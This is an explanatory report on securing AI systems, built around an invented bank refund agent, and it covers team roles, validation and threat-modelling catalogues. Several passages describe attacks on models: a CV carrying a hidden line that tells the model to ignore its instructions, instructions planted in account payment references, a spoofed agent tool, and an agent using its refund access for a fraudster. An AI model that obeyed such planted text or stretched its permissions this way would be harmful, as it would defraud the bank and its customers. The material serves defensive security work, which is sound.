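# Securing AI systems across their lifecycle by joining software engineering, statistical validation and risk management

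## Why securing an AI system takes three kinds of practice

An AI system is a model together with the software, data, tools and people through which it acts. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Some models sort things into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. A large language model (LLM) produces text, and developers can connect it to other software so that its text triggers actions. They usually call the result an agent. Securing an AI system means keeping attackers from stealing from it, disabling it or using it for their own purposes, from the first plan until its owner switches it off.

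In this invented example, a bank runs a customer-service agent that reads messages, looks up accounts and may refund fees of up to $200. The agent receives 100,000 messages a month, and the bank assumes that 100 of them, or one in a thousand, are hostile. These figures let the reader calculate how much harm a given weakness would cause.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). US executive agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" in their websites, reports and policy papers. The order's text, in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives SI the existing statutory meaning of artificial intelligence. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* gives that meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions,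 recommendations or decisions for objectives that people define, which is broad enough to include an ordinary spam filter. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* compares the federal usage with AI researchers' usual meaning of "superintelligence", a theoretical machine that surpasses people in every domain.

The change has little legal effect so far. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) finds that the order alters no statute and puts no duty on private parties. The President's science adviser must propose a new legal definition by late November 2026, but only Congress can enact one. Security teams will see both names. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, renamed its planned sets of security controls for AI *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* and left its older publications as they were.

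### Where an attacker can get in

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), classifies attacks that exploit the statistical nature of systems that learn from data. It treats an AI system as the data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deploying the model, and the surrounding software, including any private data the model can read and any tools it can operate. A system that learns from data has all the vulnerabilities of ordinary software, plus some that ordinary software lacks. For an agent like the bank's, six points of attack matter most.

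The lifecycle starts with training data, and someone who can alter that data can alter what the model learns. This is called poisoning. *Strengthening Security Throughout the ML/AI Lifecycle*, a Communications of the ACM post by the security researcher Alex Vakulov, gives an example. A team trains a malware detector on a shared public dataset to which a criminal has added records of his own programs, labeled "safe". The finished detector lets those programs through.

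Attackers can also use the model file. A model downloaded from a public site may contain an attacker's program along with the weights, and opening the file may run that program. The weights themselves can also be harmful. The Communications of the ACM post describes an attacker who retrains an open model to give users links to malicious sites, then distributes it as the original.

The software around the model includes dependencies, which are libraries that other people write and maintain. The bank's agent might use a free library to open attachments. If someone stole the maintainer's password, they could publish an update that copies every attachment to an outside server, and the bank might install it with that week's other updates.

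An attacker can also leave the system unchanged and manipulate its input. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that led vision models to classify stop signs as speed limit signs, and cases in which people wearing glasses caused misidentification in high-security settings. (The ACM post classifies a trick with special glasses as poisoning, but it belongs here because the glasses change the input, not the training data.) With a language model, the manipulated input is text. Placing text in the input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection.

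When an AI system can use tools, a wrong answer can become a wrong action. Suppose a customer tells the bank's agent that a supervisor has already approved his refund, and the agent calls the refund function for a fee the bank never charged. The customer couldn't call that function himself, so the agent used its own access on his behalf. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that such an agent could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the same tools.

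The remaining part is hosting, the machines and accounts on which everything runs. An intruder on an unpatched server can read the bank's conversations or replace the model without having to write a clever message.

An attacker can change an AI model's outputs by breaking into the machine it runs on, and attackers already know how to do that. This is a main reason why Lai and Spring, writing for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, put ordinary security first. They hold that weaknesses peculiar to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. Their premise is that "AI is a type of software system", so CISA's secure-by-design approach applies to it. Under that approach, the manufacturer treats customers' security as a core business requirement, ships a product that is secure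 with little or no configuration, and keeps this up from the first idea to the end of the product's life. For AI, this includes protecting the programs that read model files against hostile code, giving AI vulnerabilities public identifiers like those for other software, and listing models and their data in a software bill of materials, the inventory of a product's components.

The list of measures is hard to fault, but the order of priority looks less certain for an agent. Lai and Spring take their examples of AI-specific weakness from image recognition, such as cars that behave incorrectly on the road and objects hidden from security cameras. The bank's agent reads whatever strangers send it, and sending a message is far easier than breaking into a bank's server, so the ordinary measures and the model's own weakness need attention at the same time.

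### Three questions

Software engineering determines what the system can do. If ordinary code in the refund function correctly rejects any amount above $200, no message can get more out of it in a single call. If the limit is only written in the model's instructions, the bank is relying on the model to follow it every time.

David C's post uses an older attack, SQL injection, to explain why engineering cannot close that gap completely. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly written site passes it to the database, which executes it. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database can never interpret the text as a command. An LLM has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's message as one run of text, and uses all of it to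 predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers can make an attack less likely to work by marking the untrusted passage, training the model to give the developer's instructions priority, or trying to detect attacks.

David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does in parameterised queries. He argues from how the models work and offers no measurements. If he is right, an agent that reads untrusted text will fail at some rate, and someone has to measure that rate.

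Statistical validation measures how often the system fails, under what conditions, and how sure testers can be of the results. Testers have to count hostile messages separately, because overall accuracy is almost useless as a measure of the bank's exposure to attack. An agent that handled every honest message correctly but failed on all 100 hostile ones would still score 99.9%.

Risk management determines whether the resulting figure is acceptable and who decides. Vassilev and colleagues treat risk as a measure of how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. They don't recommend how much risk to tolerate, because that depends heavily on the application. One successful attack in a hundred attempts might be tolerable for an agent that refunds small fees but unacceptable for one that moves customers' savings. David C adds that risk owners need to know that some risk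 will remain whatever product they buy. He suggests that an LLM may be the wrong choice if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### What each practice misses alone

The three kinds of work usually fall to different teams, and each team can do its part well and still leave the system exposed.

David C's example of a recruiting tool shows the limits of engineering. The tool prompts an LLM to score each CV against the job's requirements. One applicant hides a line of text in his CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve him for interview, and the model does so. The tool's code works as its developers intended. It joins the scoring instruction to the CV, sends both to the model and records the result. A scan of the code could therefore find nothing wrong, because the hostile text arrives later in the CV, which code scanners don't examine.

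Testing can measure how often attacks succeed without showing how much harm each one could do. Suppose testers send the bank's agent 1,000 hostile messages and five succeed, a failure rate of 0.5%. If the bank receives 100 hostile messages a month, it should expect about one successful attack every two months. At $200 per attack, few managers would worry. But if the developers gave the agent a login that opens every customer's account, a single successful attack could expose the records of people who never wrote to the agent. The measured failure rate would still be correct, but the harm from each failure depends on permissions that the test never examined.

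Now suppose the bank keeps a thorough risk register, a list of risks with a rating, a control and a responsible manager for each. The entry for prompt injection gives the likelihood as "low" and the control as a filter on incoming messages. Nobody has tested the filter. If it stops 99 of the month's 100 hostile messages and each one that gets through obtains a full refund, the bank loses up to $200. If it stops half, the bank loses up to $10,000, yet the register entry would be the same in both cases. There is some reason to fear the worse case, because David C warns against filters that block known phrases, which attackers can evade by rewording an attack in endless ways.

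### The stages of a system's life

Vakulov's post in Communications of the ACM follows a widely used method called CRISP-DM and divides model development into six steps: understand the goals, prepare the data, train, evaluate, integrate the model into a product, and gather feedback. Security also requires a seventh stage, end-of-life planning, which Lai and Spring include in secure design.

| Stage | What the bank does | What can go wrong |
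|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chooses the agent's tasks, data and tools | The plan grants powers that the task does not need |
| Data collection | Gathers and cleans examples | An outsider plants false ones |
| Training | Trains a model or adapts an existing one, and builds the software around it | A developer installs a tampered model file or library |
| Testing | Measures failures on honest and hostile messages | The test attacks are weaker than real ones |
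| Release | Decides whether a version goes into use | An untested version goes live |
| Operation | Monitors, updates and repairs the agent | Attackers learn from their failed attempts |
| Retirement | Shuts the agent down and disposes of its data | Its old login still works |

The stages don't always run in order. A team that gets a poor test result goes back to the data or even to the plan. Retraining repeats the early stages while the agent is in service, and Vakulov lists malicious data injected during retraining among the main dangers to a training pipeline. If the bank retrains its agent on recent customer messages, people who send hostile messages contribute to its training data.

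### Deliberate attack and unintended failure

Security deals with deliberate attacks, while safety deals with unintended failures. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction by excluding from their taxonomy design and implementation flaws that cause failures, such as inaccuracy, without an adversary. The bank has a safety problem if its agent misreads an account and refunds a fee the customer owed, and a security problem if a fraudster words a message to cause that refund. The loss is the same in both cases, and the $200 limit caps it.

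The overlap goes beyond shared controls. Attacks can cause physical accidents, and Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that have made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. Even after a failure, it may be unclear whether the cause was accidental or deliberate. An employee with access to the training pipeline can damage a model through carelessness or malice, and the faulty model may look the same either way.

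The two differ most in how often the same flaw causes a failure. Suppose one odd phrasing reliably gets an undeserved refund from the bank's agent, and appears by chance in one honest message out of 50,000. The bank then makes the mistake about twice a month. A fraudster who discovers the phrasing will use it in every message he sends, and may sell it to others. A low failure rate on ordinary traffic therefore does not limit the failure rate under attack.

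## Who does the work and who can stop a release

At the bank, one person has to look for phrasing that gets the agent to grant undeserved refunds, another has to fix the weakness, and someone has to decide whether the agent may keep serving customers in the meantime. Many organisations have not settled who makes that decision. In a survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, 28% of respondents said ultimate responsibility for AI lay with the board or executives, 18% said the chief information or technology officer, 13% said the chief information security officer (CISO), and 20% did not know (*AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*, 2026).

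### Twelve roles and what each may decide

A role is a set of duties, and one person can hold several roles. The table lists what each role should produce and which decisions its holder should have authority to make.

| Role | What it produces | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Product owner | The agent's purpose, its list of tasks and its budget | Which tasks to propose and which to drop |
| Solution architect | The design: model, data sources and connections to other systems | How the parts fit together, within the security requirements |
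| Data scientist | The trained or adapted model and its first test results | How to train, and when a version is ready for others to test |
| Data engineer | Clean data with a record of its origin | Whether to quarantine a suspect batch |
| Software engineer | The code around the model, including the $200 limit | How to write that code and which libraries to use |
| Operations engineer | The running service, its logs and a way to switch it off | Whether to stop the agent in an emergency |
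| Security engineer | The threat model, the security requirements and the incident plan | Whether a version meets those requirements |
| Red team | Working attacks and written findings | What to attack and how |
| Independent validator | An estimate of how often the agent fails, and how sure that estimate is | Whether the evidence supports a release |
| Risk owner | A signed statement of which remaining risks the bank accepts | Whether to accept them, and under what limits |
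| Internal audit | A report to the board on whether the others did their work | What to inspect |
| Outside auditor | An opinion for people outside the bank | What that opinion is |

The red team and the independent validator both test the agent. The red team succeeds if it finds one working attack, while the validator has to estimate how often attacks work, which takes many attempts under stated conditions. An internal auditor checks whether the validator tested the agent properly and whether anyone acted on the result, but usually doesn't test the model or the code herself.

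The product owner and the risk owner should be different people if the organisation is large enough. The product owner has to get the agent into use, and every month of delay counts against them. The risk owner answers for the losses. At the bank, this is the executive whose budget pays for wrong refunds and who would have to explain a leak of account records.

Teams often have fewer people than roles. In *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), an interview study from the semiconductor industry, one participant said that data scientists there extract the data, prepare it and build the model because most teams lack dedicated data engineers and machine learning engineers. A data scientist who does all three can check the data for tampering, but no colleague reviews it afterward.

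### SecMLOps: eight roles and four stages

Machine learning operations (MLOps) is the practice of building, releasing and maintaining models through repeatable, largely automated steps. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds security work to every step and divides it among eight roles.

The business stakeholder sets security strategy and policy. The solution architect designs the system with security in mind from the start. The data scientist trains models to withstand attack, and the data engineer protects incoming data. The software engineer writes the surrounding code. The DevOps engineer automates testing and release and sets up monitoring. The MLOps engineer coordinates the data scientist and the data, software and DevOps engineers, and puts models into service. The eighth role, the SecMLOps engineer, works only on security. This person assesses the system, checks that it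 complies with regulations and leads the response to incidents.

The paper is inconsistent about what two of these roles should know. According to the text, the data scientist should know adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them, and the data engineer should know how attackers get at incoming data. The summary table roughly swaps the two. The text is the version to follow because it matches the work each role does.

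Zhang and colleagues arrange the work in four stages. In research and planning, the business stakeholder defines the goals and where the system will operate, and works out which laws apply, usually with outside security experts. The architect and the SecMLOps engineer list what needs protection and analyse the threats together with the data scientist. For each threat, the SecMLOps engineer estimates the likelihood, the architect estimates the effect on the system, and the MLOps engineer estimates the consequences for operations. The architect then proposes controls, and the SecMLOps engineer reviews them. The business stakeholder and the SecMLOps engineer write the policy together.

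In the design stage, the architect chooses the model, the data sources and the technology. In development, the data engineer prepares the data, and the data scientist trains, validates and exports the model. The software and DevOps engineers help turn these steps into an automated pipeline, while the MLOps engineer coordinates. In deployment, the MLOps engineer runs the model and tells the developers what its operation has taught. The SecMLOps engineer watches for attacks and revises the incident plan, with help from the MLOps and DevOps engineers.

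The paper's example policy requires both the data scientist and the SecMLOps engineer to approve each model version, so either can block it. But both are judging work they took part in, since the data scientist trained and validated the model and the SecMLOps engineer reviewed its controls. None of the paper's eight roles is an independent validator or a red team. Zhang and colleagues concede that eight roles may overwhelm an organisation with little security experience, and that small teams may have to merge some and lose some separation of duties.

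### What the pedestrian experiment tests

Zhang and colleagues applied the framework to VLPD, an existing program that finds pedestrians in street images. They used CityPersons, a dataset from 27 German cities, with 2,975 images for training and 500 for evaluation.

They attacked the program in three ways. Poisoning changed each training label with 10% probability, so that the model would learn to identify objects such as trees and streetlights as pedestrians. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an image in one step, in the direction that increases the model's error. DeepFool searches step by step for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

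They combined four defences against these attacks. CutMix pastes patches of training images into one another, which dilutes poisoned examples. Early stopping ends training once results on separate images stop improving. Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training examples. Distillation transfers what the model has learned to a second, smaller model.

The measure is the log-average miss rate, roughly the share of pedestrians the model misses, averaged over nine settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image. Lower is better. These are the results for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and less than 35% hidden:

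| Attack | Miss rate without defences | Miss rate with all four defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoning | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Poisoning and FGSM | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5% | 18.6% |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences worsened performance by 1.5 percentage points when nobody attacked, but improved it by almost 39 points under the worst pair of attacks. They helped less with pedestrians who were largely hidden. Under the same pair of attacks, the defended model missed 52.1% of these pedestrians, compared with 75.1% for the undefended one. The defences also increased the average processing time per image from 39 to 47 milliseconds.

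It is less clear that all four techniques are necessary. With 15% of labels poisoned, using all four gave a miss rate of about 22%, compared with 30% for early stopping plus adversarial training, 35% for CutMix and 40% for distillation. But in some other cases, early stopping plus adversarial training did as well as all four or better.

Stronger defence also makes the system miss more pedestrians when it is not under attack. In a separate comparison of training runs, the miss rate was 11.3% with no defence, 16.35% with adversarial training at one strength and 23.65% at twice that strength. Somebody has to decide whether fewer misses under attack justify more misses in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues leave such trade-offs to each organisation's policy. This decision seems to belong to a risk owner, since the data scientist can measure both kinds of miss but has no special authority to say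 which matters more.

The example policy requires a model to keep at least 80% of its baseline performance under single attacks of the strength used in the table, but it doesn't define performance. If performance means the share of pedestrians found, the defended model passes easily, keeping 96% of its baseline under FGSM and 92% under DeepFool, while the undefended model fails, keeping 71% and 68%. If it means the miss rate, the defended model's rises from 11.4% to 14.9% under FGSM, an increase of almost a third, and the two people who sign could reasonably disagree about whether it passes.

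The experiment tests the technical defences, not the division of roles. Every figure compares a model trained with defences against one trained with fewer or none, and one engineer could have run all the versions. In one discussion the paper describes, the data scientist showed that FGSM fooled the model, and the team then prioritised adversarial training. To find out whether the roles helped, researchers would have to give the same task to teams organised differently and count the weaknesses each team let through.

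The results also concern altered images. For language models, Zhang and colleagues propose filtering prompts, checking outputs and monitoring conversations, but their experiment includes none of these.

### Effective challenge

Bank supervisors have a name for the kind of review that SecMLOps lacks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it "effective challenge": critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about changes. The reviewers need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get a decision changed. (The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover the refund agent, but the idea carries over.)

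A reviewer who lacks any one of these can do little. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming for generative AI or work closely with it, and several described such reviewers.

Testers lacked standing more often than they lacked anything else. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers defending the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the defenders should win because that would avoid trouble later. A team testing weather software found a way to pause the sensors linked to the AI. Its managers ordered it to stop the attacks, and the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

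Red teamers can lose their independence without being told to go easy on a system, if they come to see it as its builders do. One participant said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines, and so try attacks that the model is already defended against.

A team can have experts and still lack the expertise it needs. A company building a therapy program brought in psychologists, who could advise on the questionnaires but did not know how generative AI works. The questionnaires were sound, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them.

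Ren and colleagues found their participants through social networks and referrals, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. The interviews show that these failures happen, but not how common they are.

The Federal Reserve guidance also holds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure. A separate department that approves everything adds nothing. But the guidance warns of conflicting incentives when developers and validators have different reporting lines. Incentives matter because even a careful reviewer will find it hard to stay careful if their pay depends on the launch date.

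The bank can check its own records to see whether the validator has the standing to delay a release. If the validator has reviewed thirty versions of the agent and never delayed one, either all thirty were sound or the review has no real effect on releases.

### How organisations divide the work now

The first obstacle researchers found was a lack of skills. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations in 2020 and found that most of the machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine learning systems. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues also surveyed 12 professionals about their backgrounds and their concern about attacks on models. Concern was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning.

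If that is right, the people who build models are not the ones most likely to worry about attacks, but twelve people are too few to settle it. A statistical association usually has to have a p-value, the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none exists, below 0.05. One of the security results had a p-value of 0.035 and one of the machine learning results had a p-value of 0.056, so both are close to the threshold, on opposite sides.

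Survey results differ on who leads AI security. Security Magazine reports figures from Acuvity, a company that sells AI security products, showing that chief information officers lead it in 29% of enterprises, chief data officers in 17%, infrastructure teams in 15% and chief information security officers (CISOs) in 14.5%. Security Today (2026) covers a survey of 113 CISOs from April and May 2026, in which 81% of the optimists and half of the pessimists said they owned the AI security budget. The two surveys are hard to compare because they asked different people different questions, and a CISO can control the budget without leading the work.

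In the same survey, 74% of optimistic CISOs reported clearly defined ownership of AI governance, compared with 40% of pessimistic ones. Clear ownership may make systems safer, or CISOs in well-run companies may be more optimistic in general. The survey measured how CISOs feel about their risk and did not count incidents, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Committees are more common than specialist teams, but while they can agree on a policy, they can't test or repair an agent. IANS Research's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) finds that half of organisations have a dedicated AI governance committee with members from several departments. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports that only 10% of companies had a dedicated AI security team, and that existing IT or security staff did the work in most of the others.

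Staff may not know a policy exists. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises so do the risks* describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Half of the 57 executives said their organisation had a formal AI risk programme, but only 36% of the 536 practitioners did. With so few executives, sampling error alone could move their figure by about 13 points in either direction, so the true gap may be much smaller or larger.

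Buying a model from a supplier makes responsibility even harder to assign. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with staff of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for intrusions, about their own use of LLMs. One manager asked who would be responsible for an LLM's mistake, and whether it would be the vendor. He also wondered how a customer would react to hearing that such a mistake had let ransomware through. A supplier may owe the bank compensation under their contract, but it doesn't know what permissions the bank gave the refund agent, so the bank needs its own risk owner.

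### Central, embedded and mixed teams

An organisation can keep its AI security specialists in one central team, place them inside product teams, or combine the two. The arguments for each option are based on reasoning and interviews. Neither Zhang and colleagues, who tested defences, nor Ren and colleagues, who collected experiences, compared the security of products built under different structures.

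AI Singapore, a national programme that develops AI systems with companies, uses a central team called SecureAI. At the start of a project, SecureAI explains the common risks to developers, engineers and industry partners. It then gives the project team a checklist on data, modelling, infrastructure and monitoring. For example, the checklist covers whether the dataset represents the problem and whether someone will detect and report a decline in the model's quality after release. The project team fills in the details of its design, and SecureAI replies with a risk assessment and recommendations. The two teams can repeat this exchange as the design changes, and the project's sponsors receive the final report.

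This arrangement lets a few specialists serve many projects, which matters when few companies have an AI security team. The reviewers apply the same standard to every project, and their careers don't depend on any one product. But a central team knows only what the project team writes down. If the bank's developers state that they control access to accounts but leave out that the agent's login opens all of them, a reviewer who has never seen the code may be satisfied. AI Singapore describes SecureAI as making recommendations and mentions no power to hold a project back. It also gives no figures on how the reviews affected security.

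An embedded specialist would hear about that login in the first design meeting, when it is still easy to change. In Ren and colleagues' interviews, eleven participants said that red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it came just before public release. A finding at that stage may require expensive rework and delay the launch, so managers resist it. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend testing throughout development.

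An embedded specialist may gradually start to side with the product team, because she shares its deadlines and assumptions and the head of product may write her appraisal. Embedding is also expensive, because ten products need ten specialists.

In a mixed structure, a security engineer works inside the product team but reports to a central security team, which sets the standards and runs the red team. The independent validator reports to neither team. The embedded engineer catches problems early, while people outside the product team do the final tests. The drawback is that the engineer has to satisfy both teams, and someone has to settle disputes between them.

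The bank should probably choose the mixed structure, since its agent moves money and reads private accounts. A shop whose chatbot only gives opening hours could reasonably let its developers do most of the work and pay an outsider for an occasional test.

### Responsibilities for the refund agent

A responsibility matrix sets out how involved each person is at each stage of a system's life. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a template for one but leaves the cells blank, because the right entries depend on the system. For the bank's agent, they could look like this:

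| Matter | Who does the work | Who has to agree | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and permissions | Product owner and solution architect | Security engineer | Risk owner |
| Training data | Data engineer | Data scientist | Data engineer or security engineer |
| Model and code | Data scientist and software engineer | Security engineer | Security engineer |
| Tests and attacks | Independent validator and red team | Nobody in the product team | Head of risk, if a test endangers real customers |
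| Release | Product owner requests it, operations engineer carries it out | Security engineer, independent validator and risk owner | Any of those three |
| Daily operation | Operations engineer | Security engineer, for changes to controls | Whoever is on duty |
| Retirement | Operations engineer closes the login, data engineer disposes of the data | Security engineer | Risk owner, if the bank still needs the records |

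Internal auditors are kept out of the matrix so that they can inspect the work of everyone in it. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, they generally assess whether other people's practices are rigorous and do not repeat the validation. Outside auditors can examine the same records for regulators or customers. Neither internal nor outside auditors approve individual releases.

A refusal to approve a release should hold until someone deals with its cause. A product owner who thinks the validator is wrong can bring new evidence or take the dispute to the risk owner and the head of risk. If they overrule the validator, they sign a statement of their reasons, and internal audit receives a copy.

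Stopping a live agent needs a different rule, because there may be no time for a meeting. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* argues that an organisation is less resilient than it looks on paper if it can't quickly say who may halt an AI process, under what conditions and how fast. In ISACA's 2026 poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% believed they could do so within an hour.

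Suppose a fraudster finds a phrasing that gets the agent to grant refunds at 6 p.m. on Friday, and uses a program to claim one $200 refund a minute through stolen accounts. The bank loses $12,000 an hour. If the only person allowed to stop the agent returns at 6 a.m. on Monday, the loss reaches $720,000. The operations engineer on duty should therefore be able to switch off refunds without asking anyone. The security engineer and the risk owner should both have to agree before refunds are switched on again, because restarting too early could lose the bank much more money than a needless pause would.

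Even a complete matrix can fail, and it is likely to fail over the model's permissions. The product owner asks for an agent that can look up accounts. The software engineer reuses an older program's login, which can open every account, and the operations engineer activates it. The security engineer reviews the new code, which contains no mistakes. All four have done their jobs, but none of them decided that the agent should have that much access. The bank needs one named person, here the solution architect, to keep the list of permissions and justify each entry before every release.

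Reporting lines can undermine the validator's work even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the validator answers to the head of product and finds that 5 of 1,000 attacks succeed. The head of product reasonably suggests that some of the attacks were unrealistic. The validator drops the 100 strangest, four of which had succeeded, and reports 1 success in 900. The reported failure rate falls from 0.5% to about 0.1%, but the agent is as weak as before. A validator who reports to the head of risk can still remove unrealistic attacks, but has no career reason to prefer the lower figure.

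Each red-team finding should go to a named person with a deadline. If the testers only email a report to a shared inbox, the product owner can agree with all of it and still launch the next day. The release should wait until the named person repairs the weakness, removes the permission that makes it dangerous, or obtains the risk owner's written acceptance of the risk.

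## Turning threats into requirements that can be tested

Before anyone at the bank can refuse a release, the bank has to decide what the agent must never do and what it may do only rarely. That decision starts with a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system, through which channels, and why. The bank should then use the threat model to write requirements whose violations a test can detect.

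The requirement "The agent must resist prompt injection" is too vague to test. Suppose a red team wins an undeserved refund on its 400th attempt. The developers can point to the 399 attacks that failed and the red team to the one that worked, and there is no way to decide who is right because the requirement doesn't define what counts as passing.

The bank can reach a better sentence in six steps:

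1. List the system's parts and what each part has permission to do.
2. Draw how data moves between them, and mark every point where untrusted data enters.
3. Name the attackers by the access they have, and name the harms they could cause.
4. Rank the threats.
5. Choose controls for the threats that matter most.
6. Write a requirement for each, including the result that would count as a failure.

Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025), in *AI Security Assurance*, propose a framework with much the same parts: a system overview with its data flows, security requirements, threat modelling and verification. They call it conceptual and leave trials on real systems to future work. The steps above are in that order simply because each one needs the results of the one before.

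### Parts, entrances and attackers

The bank's list includes the model, its written instructions, the message inbox, the library that opens attachments, the account lookup, the refund function and the old messages stored for retraining. The solution architect writes down what each part can read and change. This would make it obvious that the account lookup uses a login that opens every account, though it needs only the account of the customer in the conversation.

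In the drawing, each part is a box and each movement of data is an arrow. Messages and attachments come from outside. The account lookup can also return outside text, though it seems internal, because its results include payment references, which anyone can write by sending a customer one cent. A stranger could therefore put instructions to the model into an account record without contacting the agent, and a team that marks only the inbox as untrusted will miss this.

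Attackers are easier to describe by their access than by their identity. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) define three attacker positions in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. A supply chain adversary can influence libraries, model files or the records of their origin. An API-level attacker can only send requests to the running service. An insider has authorised access to data and can read or alter it. At the bank, these could be someone with the library maintainer's password, anyone with a customer account, and an employee who prepares the retraining data. Huang and colleagues assume that an attacker in any of these positions can try repeatedly.

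Attackers also differ in what they know. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the model, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as useful mainly for testing the worst case. The bank should at least assume that attackers know the agent's instructions, because getting a model to reveal them is a known attack.

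The team should describe harms as events that a manager would recognise, such as "the agent refunds a fee that the customer owed" or "the agent gives a customer a fraudster's account number to pay into". These are much easier to test for than "loss of integrity".

### Where teams get their threats

Few teams can think of every attack themselves, so most start from a published list.

STRIDE is the oldest of the four lists. Microsoft engineers devised it in the late 1990s for ordinary software, and its letters stand for six kinds of violation: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team takes each box and arrow in the drawing and asks whether each of the six could happen there. For the refund function, spoofing would be a fraudster using a stolen customer account, and repudiation would be a refund that nobody can trace to the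 message that caused it. STRIDE works on any system, but it doesn't cover how models fail. A team must already know that text in a payment reference can redirect a model before it can list that threat under elevation of privilege.

ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, run by MITRE, a US non-profit that operates research centres for the government. The July 2026 edition, *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics, which are an attacker's aims, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. It also lists techniques for achieving those aims. According to the entry on lateral movement, which is an intruder's spread from one machine or account to others, AI agents may be valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. The bank's agent also has more permissions than a standard account.

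MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define each technique's maturity level as the level of evidence behind its use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and "Demonstrated" and "Realized" are the higher levels. A team short of time can test the "Realized" techniques first, though a low level may only mean that nobody has reported an attack yet.

ATLAS changes quickly. The September 2025 version had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, while version 5.5.0 has 97 and 58, according to ThreatConnect's *CAL 3.15.4 Release Notes*. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes updates monthly. The bank should record the ATLAS version in its threat model, so that a reviewer can tell whether the team overlooked a technique or MITRE added it later.

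NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by type of system, stage of the lifecycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It is the most useful of the four for precise definitions. Prompt injection appears under four goals, which gives the bank four questions. Could a message stop the agent from working, make it act wrongly, make it reveal private data, or get it to help with something its developers tried to block? The taxonomy leaves conventional attacks on the hosting platform to other lists, so a team that used nothing else would miss the unpatched server. (NIST's web page for Vassilev and colleagues reports an error on the page where the index of attacks begins, so anyone copying the identifiers should check for the correction.)

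Cisco, which sells network and security products, published the newest of the four. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) arranges threats under 19 attacker objectives, with 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. Twenty-five of the sub-techniques are categories of harmful content, such as hate speech or unauthorised medical advice, rather than attacks. Many of the other 87 concern agents and their tools. In one example, an attacker registers a tool with the same name as a company's real database tool but a higher priority, so agents call the attacker's tool and send it their data.

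The Cisco report's text and appendix sometimes use different names for the same objective or technique. The text calls objective 5 "System Manipulation" and technique 1.3 "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection", while the appendix calls them "Persistence" and "Goal Manipulation". A team should copy names from the appendix because it has the complete list.

| List | How it sorts threats | Where it helps the bank most | What the bank must find elsewhere |
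|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | By kind of violation | Going through every box and arrow | How attackers manipulate models |
| ATLAS | By the attacker's aim at each stage | Seeing how much evidence there is for each attack | Which attacks matter for refunds |
| NIST | By system, stage, goal, access and knowledge | Describing the attacker precisely | Attacks on servers and networks |
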